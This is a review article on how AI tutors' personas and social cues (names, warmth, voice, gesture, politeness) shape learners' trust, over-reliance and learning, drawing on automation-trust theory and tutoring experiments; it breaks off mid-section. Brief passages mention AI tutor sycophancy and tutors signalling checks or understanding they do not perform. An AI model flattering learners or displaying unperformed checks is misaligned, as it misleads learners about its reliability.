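# How persona and social cues in AI tutors shape learner trust and over-reliance

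## What AI tutors, social cues, trust and reliance are

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches or coaches a learner one to one. Most recent ones work by conversation, with features such as a name, a greeting, the word "I", praise for effort, and sympathy after a mistake. Researchers call these features social cues because people associate them with other people. The consistent character that the cues create is the tutor's persona. Designers began giving teaching software faces and voices in the 1990s, hoping that learners would enjoy the work more and try harder. But a friendly, fluent tutor may also lead learners to trust it more than its accuracy warrants, so that they accept its mistakes or hand over work that would have taught them something.

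The relevant studies come from education, psychology and engineering, and they use terms differently. Some use "trust" to mean a questionnaire score, while others use it to mean accepting an answer. They also test very different kinds of software.

### Three generations of tutor

Herman the Bug is a talkative cartoon insect in Design-A-Plant, a program from North Carolina State University in which children assemble a plant that can survive in a given environment. Herman is a scripted pedagogical agent, an on-screen character that guides the learner using material made in advance. *Animated Pedagogical Agents* (Johnson, Rickel and Lester, 2000) describes a library of 30 animations and 160 audio clips, labelled by content, and an engine that combines them into sequences. When a child cannot choose a leaf, the engine selects a topic, then how direct the hint should be, and then the clips. Indirect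 hints tend to be animations, while direct ones tend to be speech.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that they often gave their characters behaviours that made them look knowledgeable or concerned, whether or not anything in the program matched that appearance. They did not expect the impression to last on its own, because a character that cannot answer a pupil's questions soon stops seeming knowledgeable.

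Intelligent tutoring systems focus on modeling the subject. The best-documented family is the Cognitive Tutors, which many American schools use for mathematics. The National Academies' *Technology and Assessment* (2002) explains their method of "model tracing", in which the software interprets each of the student's steps by comparing it with a model of how people solve such problems. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (Koedinger and Aleven, 2021) describes students filling in cells and plotting points while the software gives feedback on every entry and hints that fit the solution route they have chosen. A "skill meter" shows the software's running estimate of each skill, and the software keeps giving new problems until the student has mastered every skill.

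The last hint for a step, called the "bottom-out" hint, gives the answer. A student who clicks through to it can get past the step without doing it, so the system later has the student show the same skill without help. Over-reliance was therefore already a design problem in software with very little persona.

Khanmigo belongs to the third generation, the LLM tutors, whose replies come from a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to write ordinary prose). Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, launched it in 2023. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) ran a two-year trial of it in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In *One Click Away*, they describe a text chat window that withholds answers and responds with hints and questions about the problem on the screen. They note that older systems could mark an answer wrong and display a canned hint but could not discuss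 why the answer was wrong. Khanmigo has changed since most of that trial took place. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that it now sits inside the exercise page, opens by itself after a wrong answer, and offers little more than a hint and encouragement to a student who has not yet tried the problem. Many students also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which have no standing rule against giving the answer.

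The generations overlap, since some animated characters of the 1990s tracked a learner's steps much as an intelligent tutoring system does. But a scripted character can respond only to what its script covers. An LLM tutor replies fluently to nearly any question, whether or not the reply is correct, which removes much of the check that Johnson and colleagues were counting on.

### Four kinds of social cue

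*Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) is about anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as feelings or understanding to something that is not human. It treats anthropomorphism as the joint work of designers, who build in cues, and users, who infer a mind behind them. It sorts the cues into four kinds, each ranging from faint to strong.

Perceptual cues are features of the tutor's appearance, from two dots for eyes to a realistic face. Xiao and colleagues include the tutor's name, so even a plain chat window labeled "Khanmigo" has a perceptual cue. Linguistic cues are in the tutor's wording. For example, "I think you may have dropped a minus sign" contains a pronoun and a hedge that "Sign error, line two" lacks. The effect of linguistic cues can vary by culture. Americans find "maybe" polite, while Koreans find it evasive.

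Behavioural cues are what the tutor does and when it does it. For example, Khanmigo opens after a mistake, and Steve, an animated instructor for naval engine rooms, pauses a demonstration when the trainee looks away. Cognitive cues suggest thought, and they include reasoning aloud, admitting doubt, correcting an earlier statement and expressing empathy. "Let me check that step again" is a cognitive cue whether or not the tutor checks the step.

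Real tutors mix these types of cue. When a student made a poor choice, Cosmo, a character that taught internet routing, made a sad face, slumped and dropped its hands. The face is perceptual, the slump arguably behavioural, and the apparent sympathy cognitive. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge such overlaps, and also that they tested nothing on users, so their scheme is useful for describing a tutor but is not evidence of what any cue does. It also helps readers notice when an experiment changes several cues at once. If one group gets both a face and a warmer script, nobody can tell which mattered.

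Trust also depends on whether a cue could help a learner judge the tutor's accuracy. A tutor's face looks the same when its answer is wrong, but the tutor might express doubt more often with wrong answers, in which case a learner would benefit from heeding that doubt. Warmth, the degree to which a manner suggests friendliness and good intentions, can be present in all four kinds of cue. It differs from sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy, though the two may occur together.

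### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

The standard vocabulary for trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from this attitude. Beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely, and circumstances determine whether the person acts on that intention. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on.

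Students can trust one source more yet rely more on another. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) paired questions with correct and incorrect explanations from human experts and from AI. Students trusted the experts but relied on them little, because asking a person for help risks looking foolish. They trusted the AI less but relied on it more, because it was always available and let them stay anonymous. Predicting their reliance from a trust questionnaire would therefore have given the wrong order. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues for measuring reliance separately, through behaviour.

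The simplest measure of reliance, according to *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), is the agreement percentage, which is how often a person's decision matches the AI's advice. But this includes students who agree because they had already worked out the answer themselves. The switch percentage avoids this problem by recording the student's own answer first and counting changes towards the advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

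Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They graph capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust lies below the diagonal and leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

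A single point on that graph can hide variation in a person's trust, so Lee and See also describe trust by its specificity. Trust is specific if it varies with the function in use and with the moment. A learner with specific trust might accept a tutor's answers on fractions but check the history dates it gives.

They also find that people base trust on three kinds of information: how well the system performs, how it works, and what its makers intended. A warm manner is at most a sign of good intentions and has no bearing on performance. But people still infer good performance from warmth, and much of the concern about friendly tutors is about that inference.

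### A worked example

Suppose a tutor answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Student A accepts 78 of the right answers and 17 of the wrong ones. Student B accepts 73 right answers and 2 wrong ones. The table adds two more students for comparison, one who accepts every answer and one who accepts 80 answers chosen at random (whose figures are averages).

| Student | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Errors accepted | Correct answers rejected | Sound decisions (of 100) |
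|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 17 | 85% | 2.5% | 81 |
| B | 73 | 2 | 10% | 8.75% | 91 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 68 |

Student A accepts 95 answers and Student B accepts 75, so A trusts the tutor more on any measure that counts acceptances. But A's judgement adds almost nothing, since A makes 81 sound decisions and accepting every answer would give 80. A persona that led B to respond as A does would raise B's trust score and leave B worse off.

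A student who randomly accepts 80% of the answers from a tutor that is right 80% of the time looks perfectly calibrated, but still accepts 16 wrong answers for every 100 the tutor gives. This student lacks specificity, the ability to trust right answers more than wrong ones.

B's caution led B to reject seven good answers, a drawback that grows as tutors improve. If both students kept the same rates with a tutor that was right 98 times in 100, A would make about 96 sound decisions and B about 91. They would do equally well with a tutor that errs on roughly 8 questions in 100. This arithmetic treats the two mistakes as equally bad, but they may not be in a classroom. Accepting a wrong answer can leave a student with a false belief for years, while rejecting a right one might mean a few minutes of checking.

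People with a stronger general tendency to trust automation are not necessarily worse at judging when to trust it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which such people caught 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for less trusting people.

People sometimes under-rely on AI by rejecting good advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested human tutors and paid participants recruited online through Prolific on tutoring decisions. When participants saw only the AI's suggested label, and the label was correct, the tutors still made the wrong decision 20.6% of the time and the Prolific group 13.4%. This fits a pattern that Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, draw from older automation research, in which novices rely too much on automation and experts too little. However, a control group that saw no suggestions had a higher "under-reliance"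 score, so the measure must include some ordinary errors.

### Three beliefs that can be right or wrong

Acceptance rates don't measure the other form of over-reliance, because a student who copies 80 correct answers has accepted no errors but may have learned nothing. To detect this, researchers have to look at what learners believe, and three beliefs are worth distinguishing.

One false belief is about the subject being taught. In electronics, a loop current is an imagined current that flows around a loop of a circuit. An incorrect explanation in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* described it as flowing through a single component. If a student accepts this, an ordinary test question will expose the mistake.

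Learners also hold beliefs about their own learning, which researchers can test by comparing learners' predicted scores with their actual ones. Practice with an AI is a poor basis for these predictions. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* that students do better on mathematics practice and writing tasks while they have the tool, but that results are mixed when they work without it. Qadir and Mumtaz describe an experiment in which students with generative AI did better during practice but then 17% worse on exams than peers who had never used it.

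The remaining belief is about whether the tutor understands, whether it cares, and how often it is right. Qadir and Mumtaz fear that students will come to treat a humanlike program as a mentor or an authority. Their data are weak evidence of how often this happens, because they come from about 105,000 comments on YouTube videos, mostly AI-generated philosophical debates, rather than from students working with a tutor.

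These beliefs can vary independently. One student may know that the tutor has no feelings but still overestimate its ability in algebra, while another may believe that it likes her and still notice every mistake it makes.

### Effect size, retention and transfer

Studies of learning usually report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. Researchers write it as *d*, as *g* (which corrects for small samples) or as a number of SD. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a class with an animated tutor averages 3 points more than a class without one, the effect size is 0.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

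Oreopoulos and Low put the average effect of human tutoring programmes at roughly 0.3 SD. Their own estimate for Khan Academy with Khanmigo was 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. Because the comparison group had its usual remedial lessons, that estimate combines the effects of the practice software and the chatbot, and the effect of the chatbot or its persona can't be separated out.

An effect size also depends on the test used. Retention means remembering what a lesson taught, such as the definition of loop current a week later. Transfer means applying it to new problems, such as using loop current to analyse an unfamiliar circuit. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, built AI help into a routine that kept students practising until they had mastered an exercise. The gains on a delayed test were only marginally significant and were concentrated on the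 material students had practised, which is closer to retention than to transfer. Many studies have no delayed test. Of more than 800 papers on AI in schools, Fesler and colleagues found 20 with strong causal evidence, and they note that much of the research looks only at short-term outcomes, sometimes after a single twenty-minute session.

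## Theories of how social cues affect learners

Most theories about friendly tutors address learning or trust, but not both. Education researchers study whether a face or a kind word makes students work harder or distracts them, while trust researchers study whether the same cues make people check answers less. Both groups build on an idea from the early 1990s, and one of its founding experiments used a computer tutor with almost no persona.

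### Computers as social actors

Clifford Nass and his colleagues proposed that people treat computers as social actors. When a machine gives a cue that normally comes from a person, such as praise, it triggers a habit that evolved when only living things behaved socially, and the user follows the usual social rule without deciding to. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) describes people applying social rules to computers "mindlessly", even while denying that computers deserved such treatment. Nass and Byron Reeves claimed that everyone responds this way, regardless of age or experience with technology.

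Their politeness experiment, published in 1994, drew on people's tendency to give a kinder answer to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party who asks about that person. Thirty Stanford undergraduates worked with a computer that showed them 20 facts about American culture and gave them a 12-question test. It then told them all that they had got the same eight questions right, and praised its own teaching. The students rated the computer on adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly", ten of them on the same computer, ten on an identical one in another room, and ten on paper. The ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one, even though the tutor had no face or voice and referred to itself as "this computer".

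*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the two computer conditions with 132 people, following the original scripts. The average was 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar's explanation is that hardly anyone in 1994 had met a computer that behaved socially, and the effect of a new technology wears off. Similarly, robot tutors for children have an early advantage over ordinary teaching that shrinks after three weeks.

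The result has other possible explanations. Heyselaar acknowledges that people used to cloud services may have assumed the first computer could see what they typed on the second, and so been polite on both. The scores fit this explanation because 5.7 is close to the "polite" score from 1994, though comparing ratings across three decades and two countries is risky. Age may also matter. Heyselaar's participants averaged 23, and a preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports no effect among people aged 18 to 29 but one among older adults, especially those aged 43 to 51.

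Studies of language models show a similar pattern. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, showed 1,485 American adults a simulated model answering questions. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, found it less humanlike and trusted it less than older groups did. So the original theory looks weakest for people of university age, who are among the most likely to use an AI tutor. But adding a voice that read the same text aloud made the system seem more humanlike and more accurate to every age group, so young adults still respond to some social cues.

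LLM tutors also differ greatly from the machines Nass used. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that his experiments typically involved single interactions with fixed-rule computers, while current chatbots adapt to the user and carry information forward. People's responses to chatbots are also not entirely mindless. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that the AI's advantage appeared only when it was labeled as human, whereas a reflex triggered by the conversation alone shouldn't depend on the label.

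This theory predicts more clearly that students will be polite to a tutor than that they will believe it. A student might thank the tutor, rate it generously and avoid contradicting it without being convinced by what it says. A trust questionnaire inside the tutor's own chat window could therefore give inflated scores.

### Effort and attention

Social agency theory, associated with the psychologist Richard Mayer, builds on the same social response to explain how social cues can improve learning. In a handbook chapter, Mayer and Fiorella write that these cues create a sense of partnership with the instructor, which motivates the learner to do more "generative processing", the work of organising new material and connecting it to existing knowledge. This should deepen understanding, most visibly on transfer tests. The theory supports using polite or conversational wording, a human voice, and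 characters that gesture and make eye contact. Just putting a character on the screen doesn't necessarily help.

*The Cognitive-Affective-Social Theory of Learning in digital Environments (CASTLE)* (Schneider, Beege and colleagues, 2021) extends the chain to emotions and to how learners monitor their own understanding. For example, a learner with no objective standard may judge her ability by comparing herself with an artificial character. The researchers expect learners to respond more strongly when cues are stronger and more numerous, and when the material is interactive. The prediction for a text-based LLM tutor is therefore mixed, because text conveys little social presence (the sense that somebody is there) but the tutor is far more interactive than any scripted character.

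Cognitive load theory starts from the limits of working memory, which can handle only a few new elements at a time. Difficult material uses up some of that capacity, and poor presentation uses up more. *Do a pedagogical agent's clothing and an animated video's setting affect learning?* applies this to animated tutors, which may be "seductive details", meaning interesting but irrelevant. If so, a learner who watches the character has less capacity left for the material and learns less. This can happen even when the learner likes the character, so a tutor could make a lesson more enjoyable but less effective. A chat tutor with no picture avoids the visual distraction, but reading its encouragement still takes up working memory.

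Gestures can help distinguish between the two theories, because a character that moves its hands without pointing is behaving socially but not directing attention. In *Getting the Point*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave 123 Chinese undergraduates a two-minute lesson on how nerve cells transmit signals. The on-screen character pointed to the exact part being discussed, pointed vaguely towards the diagram, moved its hands without pointing, or stood still. Social agency theory predicted that all three kinds of gesture would work better than standing still.

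The group that saw exact pointing averaged 6.95 on a transfer test a week later, while the other groups averaged between 3.94 and 4.18. Eye tracking showed that this group had also looked longer at the relevant parts of the diagram. These results favour guided attention over partnership as the explanation, as do the students' ratings of their own mental effort, which barely differed between groups. However, students did not find the gesturing characters significantly more humanlike than the motionless one, so the gestures may have been poor social cues. If so, the experiment is a weaker test of partnership than it appears.

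Both theories could be true, with the result depending on whether learners gain more from the extra effort than they lose from the distraction. *Effectiveness of multimedia pedagogical agents predicted by diverse theories* (2021), a meta-analysis, found a small average benefit from characters (*g* = 0.20), which suggests that the gain is usually slightly larger than the loss.

Neither theory was designed for a tutor that makes mistakes. If the explanation is wrong, extra effort could help a student notice that it doesn't make sense, but it could also lead her to form a more elaborate and durable false belief.

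### Why a learner might stop checking

People judge whether a stranger means well separately from whether the stranger is capable. Psychologists call these judgements warmth and competence, or communion and agency. If learners judge AI tutors the same way, kindness should make a tutor seem better-intentioned but not more capable.

Brummernhenrich, Paulus and Jucks (2025), in *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, had 284 university students read a conversation in which a chatbot or a human teacher gave a student feedback, phrased either politely or directly. Readers rated the polite version higher on benevolence and communion, and the direct version higher on agency. On agency at least, this is evidence against the worry that learners mistake warmth for ability. Readers also rated the chatbot less benevolent than the teacher. The participants judged feedback given to someone else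 and had no decision to make, so the experiment measured impressions, not reliance.

Friendly wording does not reliably make a chatbot seem warmer. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), a near-replication of an earlier study of companies' chatbots, found that a conversational style increased social presence but had no significant total effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed.

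A learner can also become less careful without thinking any better of the tutor's ability. Epistemic vigilance is the checking people do before they believe a source, and they may do less of it when the source seems to be on their side. *Digital anthropomorphism and the psychology of trust in generative AI tutors* (2025), an opinion article, proposes that humanlike cues create an impression of empathy and authority. This impression produces emotional trust, which lowers vigilance and leads to dependence. Students may also feel guilty about questioning a friendly machine. The article presents these links as hypotheses that still need testing in classrooms.

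The argument is plausible because some people lie, so good intentions are a useful sign that a human source can be trusted. But an LLM tutor that drops a minus sign is not trying to deceive anyone, so a student who considers only whether it means well will miss the error. To test this account, researchers would have to record whether students check the tutor's answers, for instance by opening the textbook.

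Automation bias is a tendency to over-rely on machines even when their output conflicts with good sense. The machine does not need to seem warm for this to happen. Users expect it to be accurate, so they rely on its output instead of checking, and they follow its mistakes. Qadir and Mumtaz cite work by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which operators with very reliable but imperfect automated aids did worse than people with no aid. The operators missed 55% of events when the aid failed, and they followed its incorrect directions nearly every time.

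If people defer to a tutor because it seems like a calculator, jokes and sympathy might make them defer less. A blunt, impersonal tutor could then be riskier, and in some experiments people did follow a robotic agent more than a humanlike one. The effect may reverse once the learner catches a mistake. Qadir and Mumtaz describe "algorithm aversion", in which people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same error. This aversion protects only learners who can recognise the error, which beginners often can't do.

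### Perceiving a mind in a chatbot

*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting et al., 2025) argues that perceiving a mind in a chatbot can motivate students and help them learn, but also leads them to trust its output whether or not it is correct. In its account, humans evolved to over-detect other agents because failing to notice a lion can be fatal, while mistaking the wind for one does little harm. Conversation is an especially strong sign of an agent, so students perceive a mind in a chatbot.

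The claim that conversation leads people to perceive a mind has the best support. Reinecke and colleagues describe an experiment in which a furry box answered an adult's speech with beeps. When the box then turned, infants of 12 to 13 months followed its "gaze" as they would a person's. Adults are less easily fooled but respond similarly. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review in which users attributed beliefs and intentions to systems that they acknowledged had none. This effect was most robust when the system used language and responded to what users did.

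The way a chatbot is introduced can also shape what people expect of it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The companion video changed which mental capacities viewers attributed to the models. A school that introduces its software as a "study buddy" may therefore affect how students see it before they use it. The experiment didn't vary the chatbot's own manner, though.

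The idea that perceiving a mind in a chatbot motivates learners is still conjecture. Reinecke and colleagues rely on studies of illustrations, such as blood platelets drawn with arms and legs. Some humanlike detail improved motivation, retention and transfer, but students who saw the most humanlike pictures did no better than those who saw the least humanlike ones. Reinecke and colleagues write that whether a conversational tutor has similar benefits "remains to be seen".

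Researchers have tested more directly whether people trust an AI more when they perceive it as having a mind, and the results complicate the argument. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults how capable they thought ChatGPT was of consciousness and 20 other mental states. The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice that was labelled as ChatGPT's but came from earlier participants, and they could then change their answer.

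People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT reported more general trust in its advice (*r* = 0.25), but they did not follow the advice more often (*r* = −0.10). Participants followed it more if they thought ChatGPT was more intelligent, and slightly less if they thought it had more feeling. This suggests that a persona that seems clever poses a bigger risk of over-reliance than one that seems emotional. But the study is correlational, since every participant rated the same chatbot. Colombatto and colleagues note that perceived feelings might matter more for personal advice than for population figures. Tutoring often mixes factual and personal advice, for instance when a discouraged student asks whether to drop a course.

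Reinecke and colleagues expect perceiving a mind to make students accept wrong answers in particular, but they have not tested this. Colombatto's participants were poor at telling good advice from bad. They switched in 58% of disagreements, although the figures imply that the advice was right in only about half of them, and their accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% to 63.1%. The analysis did not separate good advice from bad, so it can't show whether perceiving a mind made people worse at telling them apart.

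### Predictions for one wrong answer

Suppose a tutor called Maya greets a student by name, praises her effort and tells her that 6 ÷ ½ is 3, when the correct answer is 12. An unnamed tutor gives another student the same wrong answer in one impersonal sentence. The table compares each theory's predictions for the two students. Some entries apply a theory beyond the cases it was developed for.

| Theory | Motivation | Accepting the wrong answer |
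|---|---|---|
| Computers as social actors | No clear prediction | Less open disagreement, though private belief may not change |
| Social agency theory | More effort to understand | Unclear, since effort could expose the error or entrench it |
| Cognitive load theory | No prediction | More likely, if the friendly talk takes attention from the arithmetic |
| Warmth and competence | Maya seems kinder, which may encourage her | No more likely, unless kindness passes for ability |
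| Lowered epistemic vigilance | More encouraged and at ease | More likely, because she checks less |
| Automation bias | No prediction | Less likely, because Maya seems less like a calculator |
| Perceived mind | Higher | More likely; on the results of Colombatto and colleagues, only if Maya seems intelligent |

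## Experiments on tutor characters, motivation and learning

Researchers have tested for nearly thirty years whether a character like Maya makes a lesson more enjoyable and more effective. Almost all of their characters followed a script and taught correct material, so the experiments are useful evidence about motivation and learning but weak evidence about what students do when a likeable tutor is wrong.

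### The persona effect

The term "persona effect" comes from an experiment with Herman the Bug, the cartoon insect in Design-A-Plant. In *The Persona Effect*, Lester, Converse and colleagues (1997) had 100 middle-school pupils (average age 12) design eight plants for four environments. Each pupil spent about an hour with one of five versions of Herman. All five looked and sounded the same. They introduced the problems, congratulated pupils on correct choices, and celebrated a finished plant by skiing down a mountain or bungee jumping.

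The versions differed in the advice they gave. According to Lester and colleagues, the fully expressive Herman could explain a principle in an animation, state it aloud ("small leaves are struck by less sunlight"), or tell the pupil what to choose. Three other versions each used one of these methods. The "muted" Herman gave no advice on plant parts affected by the environment, but he still told pupils what to pick where the choice made no difference.

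Afterwards, the pupils answered 18 questions about the program and Herman, most on a five-point scale. The table gives the average ratings for five of these questions.

| Question | Fully expressive | Animated principles | Spoken principles | Direct instructions | Muted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believability of his advice | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Usefulness of his advice | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
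| Helpfulness with errors | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Wanting his help with homework | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| His knowledge compared with a science teacher's | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Pupils found the muted Herman's advice as useful as the fully expressive Herman's, and nearly as believable, even though the muted version left out the advice that mattered. But they learned less from it. Scores on a 13-question test rose less with the muted Herman and the version that only gave instructions than with the three versions that explained principles.

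This looks like poor calibration, but there are other explanations. Each pupil met only one Herman and had nothing to compare him with. Some may have been thinking of his correct instructions about the parts that made no difference. The pupils also saw limits to Herman's knowledge, giving one of the lowest ratings on the form to how it compared with a science teacher's.

Lester and colleagues defined the persona effect as the strong positive effect that a lifelike character's presence can have on how students perceive a lesson, even if the character is not expressive. Their experiment can't establish this effect, because every pupil had a character. The high ratings might have come from the plant game, or from the novelty, in 1997, of animation and music on a computer. The researchers recognised this and proposed a follow-up with no character.

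The evidence on learning is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports a significant overall rise in test scores, but the printed statistic, F(1, 99) = 2.88, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The statistic may be a misprint. The difference between the five versions does meet the threshold.

### Voice and image

Lester then joined Roxana Moreno, Richard Mayer and Hiller Spires to run experiments that included groups with no character. In Moreno, Mayer and colleagues (2001), *The case for social agency in computer-based teaching*, college students and then seventh-graders learned about plant design from a computer lesson. Some heard a character explain the material, while others saw the same graphics without the character and read the same explanations on the screen. The students with the character did better on transfer tests and found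 the lesson more interesting, but they did no better on retention.

That comparison changed the character and the voice together. Moreno and colleagues separated the two in two later experiments, one with a cartoon character and the other with a video of a human face. They varied whether the words were spoken or written, and whether the character or face was visible. Students who heard speech did better on retention and transfer. Seeing the character made no difference to test scores.

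So in this software the benefit came from the persona's voice, and its picture added nothing measurable to learning. In another of the five experiments, students who took part in designing the plants remembered more of the material and applied it better to new problems than students who learned the same material without taking part.

A tutor's voice could help students learn for reasons that aren't social. Students can look at a diagram while listening to an explanation, but not while reading one. If that is the main reason a voice helps, speech should help most in lessons full of pictures and do little for a student discussing an essay with a chatbot.

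Comparing a human voice with a synthetic one can help separate the two explanations, since both leave the eyes free. In *Fostering social agency in multimedia learning*, Atkinson, Mayer and Merrill (2005) found that students who learned from a character with a human voice scored higher than those who heard a synthetic voice, on both near transfer (problems much like those in the lesson) and far transfer (less similar ones). This result became known as the voice effect and favoured the social explanation.

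Later results weakened the case for the voice effect. Mayer and DaPra (2012), in *An embodiment effect in computer-based learning with animated pedagogical agents*, compared human and machine voices and found that voice alone made no significant difference to retention or transfer. Craig and Schroeder (2017), in *Reconsidering the voice effect when learning from a virtual human*, compared a recorded human voice with an old speech engine and a modern one. Learners did at least as well on transfer with the modern engine as with the recording, and rated the two equally credible. The old engine did worse. The voice effect found in 2005 may therefore have come largely from unpleasant machine voices, which few current tutors have.

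A voice that no longer affects learning may still affect trust. In the survey experiment by Cohn and colleagues, a voice made a language model seem more accurate. Adding speech to a tutor may therefore lead learners to believe it somewhat more, whether or not it helps them learn.

Who appears on the screen seems to matter even less than whether anyone appears at all. Zhao, Mayer and colleagues had college students watch a video lesson on chemical bonds, presented either by the original human instructor or by an animated character who was male or female and Asian, Black or White. Retention and transfer did not differ significantly between the human instructor and the characters.

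### Conversational and polite wording

Wording matters more than pictures for a chat tutor, which may have no picture at all. In some of the simplest experiments on wording, Mayer, Fennell and colleagues (2004), in *A personalization effect in multimedia learning*, replaced "the" with "your" in 12 places in a narrated animation about breathing, so that "the lungs" became "your lungs". In three experiments, students who heard the conversational version did better on transfer tests but not on retention tests.

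Other researchers have found the same with larger changes to the wording. A meta-analysis by Ginns, Martin and Marsh (2013), *Designing Instructional Text in a Conversational Style*, found an average benefit of *d* = 0.30 for retention and *d* = 0.54 for transfer, which is large for such an easy change.

It is less clear why conversational wording works. According to social agency theory, friendly wording makes learners feel like partners and so try harder. *How Effective is Emotional Design?* (Brom, Stárková and D'Mello, 2018) notes that in the evidence collected by Ginns and colleagues, conversational texts seemed friendlier but did not make learners more interested. Wording such as "your lungs" might instead help students connect the explanation to their own bodies. In that case, a tutor could get much of the benefit by talking about the learner, without talking about itself or pretending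 to have feelings.

A tutor's wording can also be made more polite. A direct tutor tells the student to convert the units, while a polite one suggests doing it together or asks whether the student would like to. McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer (2011), in *A politeness effect in learning with web-based intelligent tutors*, gave college students chemistry problems with hints and feedback in one of these styles. Among students who knew little chemistry, those with the polite tutor did better on an immediate test (*d* = 0.78) and a delayed one (*d* = 0.51). Among students who knew more, those with the polite tutor tended to do worse on both the immediate test (*d* = −0.47) and the delayed one (*d* = −0.13).

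A plausible explanation is that beginners need protecting from embarrassment, while better-prepared students find the extra words tiresome. This is a problem for persona designers because the students who gain most from a gentle manner are also the least able to notice the tutor's mistakes. If politeness lowers vigilance, it would do so in the students who most need to be vigilant. McLaren and colleagues' tutor gave correct hints, so their results can't show whether politeness has this effect.

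### Gesture, enthusiasm and mixed cues

Moreno and colleagues' result was about a character's visible presence, but a character that moves like a teacher may help students more than one that is only visible. Mayer and DaPra had students watch a four-minute presentation on solar cells twice, with an animated character standing beside the slides. Across three experiments, students did better on transfer tests when a character with a human voice also gestured, changed expression, shifted its gaze and moved its body. In the experiment that also varied the voice, these movements helped when the character had a human voice but not when it had a machine voice.

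That last finding suggests that the effect of one cue depends on the others, so their effects can't simply be added up. A character that gestures but speaks in a robotic voice may just seem odd.

Whether an enthusiastic character helps also seems to depend on the learner's mental load. *Pedagogical agent design for K-12 education*, by Zhang, Jaldi and colleagues, reviews 44 studies that compared character designs among schoolchildren. It describes an experiment by Beege and colleagues in which learners under heavy mental load did better on multiple-choice questions with a neutral character, while those under a lighter load did better with an enthusiastic one.

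The most direct test of mixed cues in an AI tutor is *When Warmth Hurts Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2026), which varied a tutor's sociability (roughly, its warmth) and agency (roughly, how capable it seemed). It compared four kinds of tutor, with each quality either present or absent. Sociability improved retention and agency improved transfer, but combining them impaired transfer.

If Wang and Deng's result holds up, the usual plan of making a tutor as friendly and impressive as possible would be a mistake for any lesson that aims at understanding. There are at least two possible explanations. Processing both sets of cues may leave students with less attention for the material, as cognitive load theory would predict. Or students may be most willing to leave the thinking to a tutor that seems both kind and capable. That would harm transfer more than retention, because a student can memorise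 an explanation without having worked through it. However, the result comes from a conference poster whose abstract gives neither a sample size nor effect sizes, so it should be replicated before anyone designs a tutor around it.

A character's role can also change how learners feel about it. In *Agent Persona and Motivational Discourse*, a 2026 experiment with 55 participants, Sakdavong, Coyco and colleagues found that participants felt more affiliation with a character presented as a peer. But affiliation is an attitude, and researchers who measure only attitudes can miss the effect on learning. Zhang and colleagues found that children clearly preferred some characters to others, but the preferred designs did not always teach better. Learners' gender or ethnicity often shaped these preferences. They also found little research that examined perceptions and learning together.

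### Is it the character or the teaching?

Tutor characters usually come with extra teaching. Herman, for example, gave spoken hints, and other characters point at diagrams or give feedback after a mistake. In *Five design principles for experiments on the effects of animated pedagogical agents* (2005), Richard Clark and Sunhee Choi objected that many experiments compared a lesson that had a character and better teaching with a lesson that had neither. When the group with the character learned more, the experimenters credited the character, although the better teaching could have caused the gain.

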